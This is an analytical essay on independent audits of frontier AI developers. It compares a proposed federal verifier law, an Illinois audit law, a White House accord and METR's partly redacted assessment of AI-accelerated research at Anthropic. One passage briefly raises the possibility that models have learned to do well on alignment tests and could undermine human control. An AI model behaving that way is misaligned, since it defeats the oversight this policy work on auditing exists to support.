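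The verifier would get access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and would have to report any important limits on that access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report that. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings, somewhat like the backchecks in Gujarat.

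The provisions on repairs are weaker. Within 14 days of a report, the developer would have to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommended repairs, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. A developer that failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not itself set a fine for failing to make the repairs. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could write rules that made some repairs compulsory. Whether developers had to fix serious defects that posed no imminent risk would depend on those rules.

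The developer would also choose its own verifier from those with a license. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer then failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find. As with reputation, the threat works only if the problem is eventually discovered.

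The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could sue only for willful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This would let verifiers give frank opinions without fearing that an honest mistake might bankrupt them, but a merely careless verifier would risk little more than its license.

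### The White House accord

While the bill is pending, the nearest deadlines come from a voluntary agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord without deadlines in September 2026, then agreed to some deadlines in early December. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

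The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor had not yet seen any documents. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks a public promise but no law.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its assessment, published in November 2026, shows what an outside team can achieve with unusually good access, and how much of its evidence can still be kept secret.

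In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. The distinction matters because the company's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

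Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI models, mostly to analyze the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore audited records that Anthropic supplied and ran no tests of its own on those models.

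Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but warned that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much.

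That range was too wide for the benchmark figures to show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

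METR could compare the public version with the private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement left out much of that uncertainty. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered the omission, however good their statistics.

Anthropic has since changed its position. In a securities filing the week METR published, the company warned that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed to the change, though Anthropic was evidently already moving in that direction.

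Readers could check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

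Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, and suspects that METR's unpublished case is stronger than its published one. That may be right, but METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence, and METR in turn had to trust Anthropic's records. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. METR's access looks closer to assurance level AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but only for one question about one company.

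The terms can vary even between the same two organizations. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another section of Anthropic's report under an older agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. But the right of veto still matters, because the public may never hear about a review that a company blocks.

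### Comparing the terms

| Arrangement | Access | Choice and payment | Repeat testing | Publication | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law sets requirements | Developer hires | New audit every year | Required | Fines for breaking the law |
| EU code | Enough for the tests | Developer appoints | Commission can run its own | Summary where needed | Commission can require repair or withdrawal |
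| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | All information reasonably needed | Developer hires from licensed firms | Government can order it | Redacted report within 30 days | Emergency orders, and possibly future rules |
| White House accord | No minimum in the December deadlines | Developer hires | None in the deadlines | None in the deadlines | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Extensive, but Anthropic could refuse requests | Anthropic invited METR and did not pay it | Needs Anthropic's consent | Conclusions public, much evidence redacted | None |

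In every row, the developer chooses who examines it. The FRONTIER Act would forbid tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, as well as any financial interest between the two firms. These rules would remove the crudest incentives to cheat, but an auditor might still be lenient to keep the client. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, but none of these arrangements does either.

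The FRONTIER Act has the best protection against excessive redaction. The developer would have to describe and justify its redactions to the public report. The government could see the unredacted report on request, and officials who thought the developer had removed too much could have the Commerce Department review it. Under those terms, the public might have learned no more about Anthropic's research from METR's assessment, but someone outside the company would have had a say in what stayed secret.

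### Why make audits compulsory?

Under a voluntary system, the developers with the most to hide can decline audits. They may lose little by doing so, because buyers don't reliably treat silence as bad news. Openness can even be a disadvantage. Anthropic invited METR in and then faced headlines about how fast it was accelerating. A company that lets nobody in avoids such headlines. A legal requirement would remove this advantage of secrecy, at least among the companies it covers.

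Brundage and colleagues say that more public information would not be enough, because some of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A description of a security system, for example, may help thieves as much as customers. An auditor can examine the details and publish a conclusion. Compulsory audits could also protect people who never use the product and so can't put pressure on the seller by refusing to buy it.

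### Are the methods ready?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to verify much, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Cotra sees useful roles for auditors but thinks it is more important for investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators.

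Many useful checks do not require a mature science of AI risk. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own procedures and whether its public report matches the private one. An auditor can also identify weak arguments without better measurements. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

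This is a good defense of compliance audits, but it doesn't work as well for the FRONTIER Act's requirement to judge whether safeguards are adequate. A verifier can give a well-informed opinion on that, but a government license may make the opinion sound more certain than it is. The bill would, however, require license applicants to explain how they planned to keep up with the technology, and verifiers whose methods became obsolete would lose their licenses. Lawmakers could also require verifiers to publish the evidence behind their opinions unless there was a specific reason to withhold it, which would bring the audits closer to what Cotra wants.

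### Are there enough auditors?

The Illinois audits begin in 2028, which leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. As a rough guide to the work involved, METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, for one main question. If a full audit had ten questions of that size, it would take about six person-years per company, or 36 for six companies.

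That is a small number of people for such a rich industry, but they may be hard to find outside the companies. Someone who can judge a frontier developer's training records has probably worked for one, or hopes to. Cooling-off periods would further reduce the number of eligible people.

Lawmakers can phase the requirement in. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client, and verifiers could hire specialist subcontractors. The drawback of phasing in is that models will keep improving while the auditors train. If auditors remain scarce, examining a few dangerous capabilities properly would make more sense than having inexperienced auditors complete a long checklist.

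### What would audits cost?

At $500,000 per person-year, the six person-years in the example would cost a company $3 million annually. That is about 0.1 percent of yearly AI spending for a developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, with $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would be almost 1 percent for a developer that had spent $1 billion over the same period, though such a company would need only the cheaper compliance audit.

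Besides paying the auditors, a company must have its engineers answer questions and prepare records, and every outsider who sees its secrets could leak them. These burdens may outweigh the fees. Bills and contracts can reduce the risk of leaks by making auditors work on site and restricting what they copy, but these restrictions can also prevent auditors from checking their work later. The FRONTIER Act tries to balance security with effective auditing by allowing only narrow security restrictions on verifiers and requiring verifiers to report any that seriously limited their work.

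The bill's audit provisions would not make a developer wait for its verifier's approval before releasing a model. This limits the delays that companies may also worry about, but people could use a defective model for months before the next report.

### Could an audit make matters worse?

An audit that finds little may still persuade people that someone is in control. Gyges (2026) makes this complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* about Anthropic's plan to give METR employee-like access, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some AI company staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators,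 including that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a rule against equity does not rule out friendships with the company's staff.

METR has nevertheless published several conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. This is evidence that METR reports bad news, but weaker evidence of what would happen if Anthropic wanted to stop it from doing so. Gyges's point about authority is an argument for compulsory audits, because a developer cannot withdraw access that the law requires.

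The complaint about closeness also applies to compulsory audits. Gujarat's audits were compulsory before the experiment, yet the auditors that plants hired often reported illegal pollution as legal. A law that makes AI companies hire auditors could likewise produce a steady supply of favorable reports, and regulators might relax because of them. Assigning auditors independently would address part of this danger, but a customer who hears that a model's developer has "passed an audit" may still not realize that the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own rules. Each published result should therefore state what the auditor examined, what they took on trust, and which version of the model was in use at the time.
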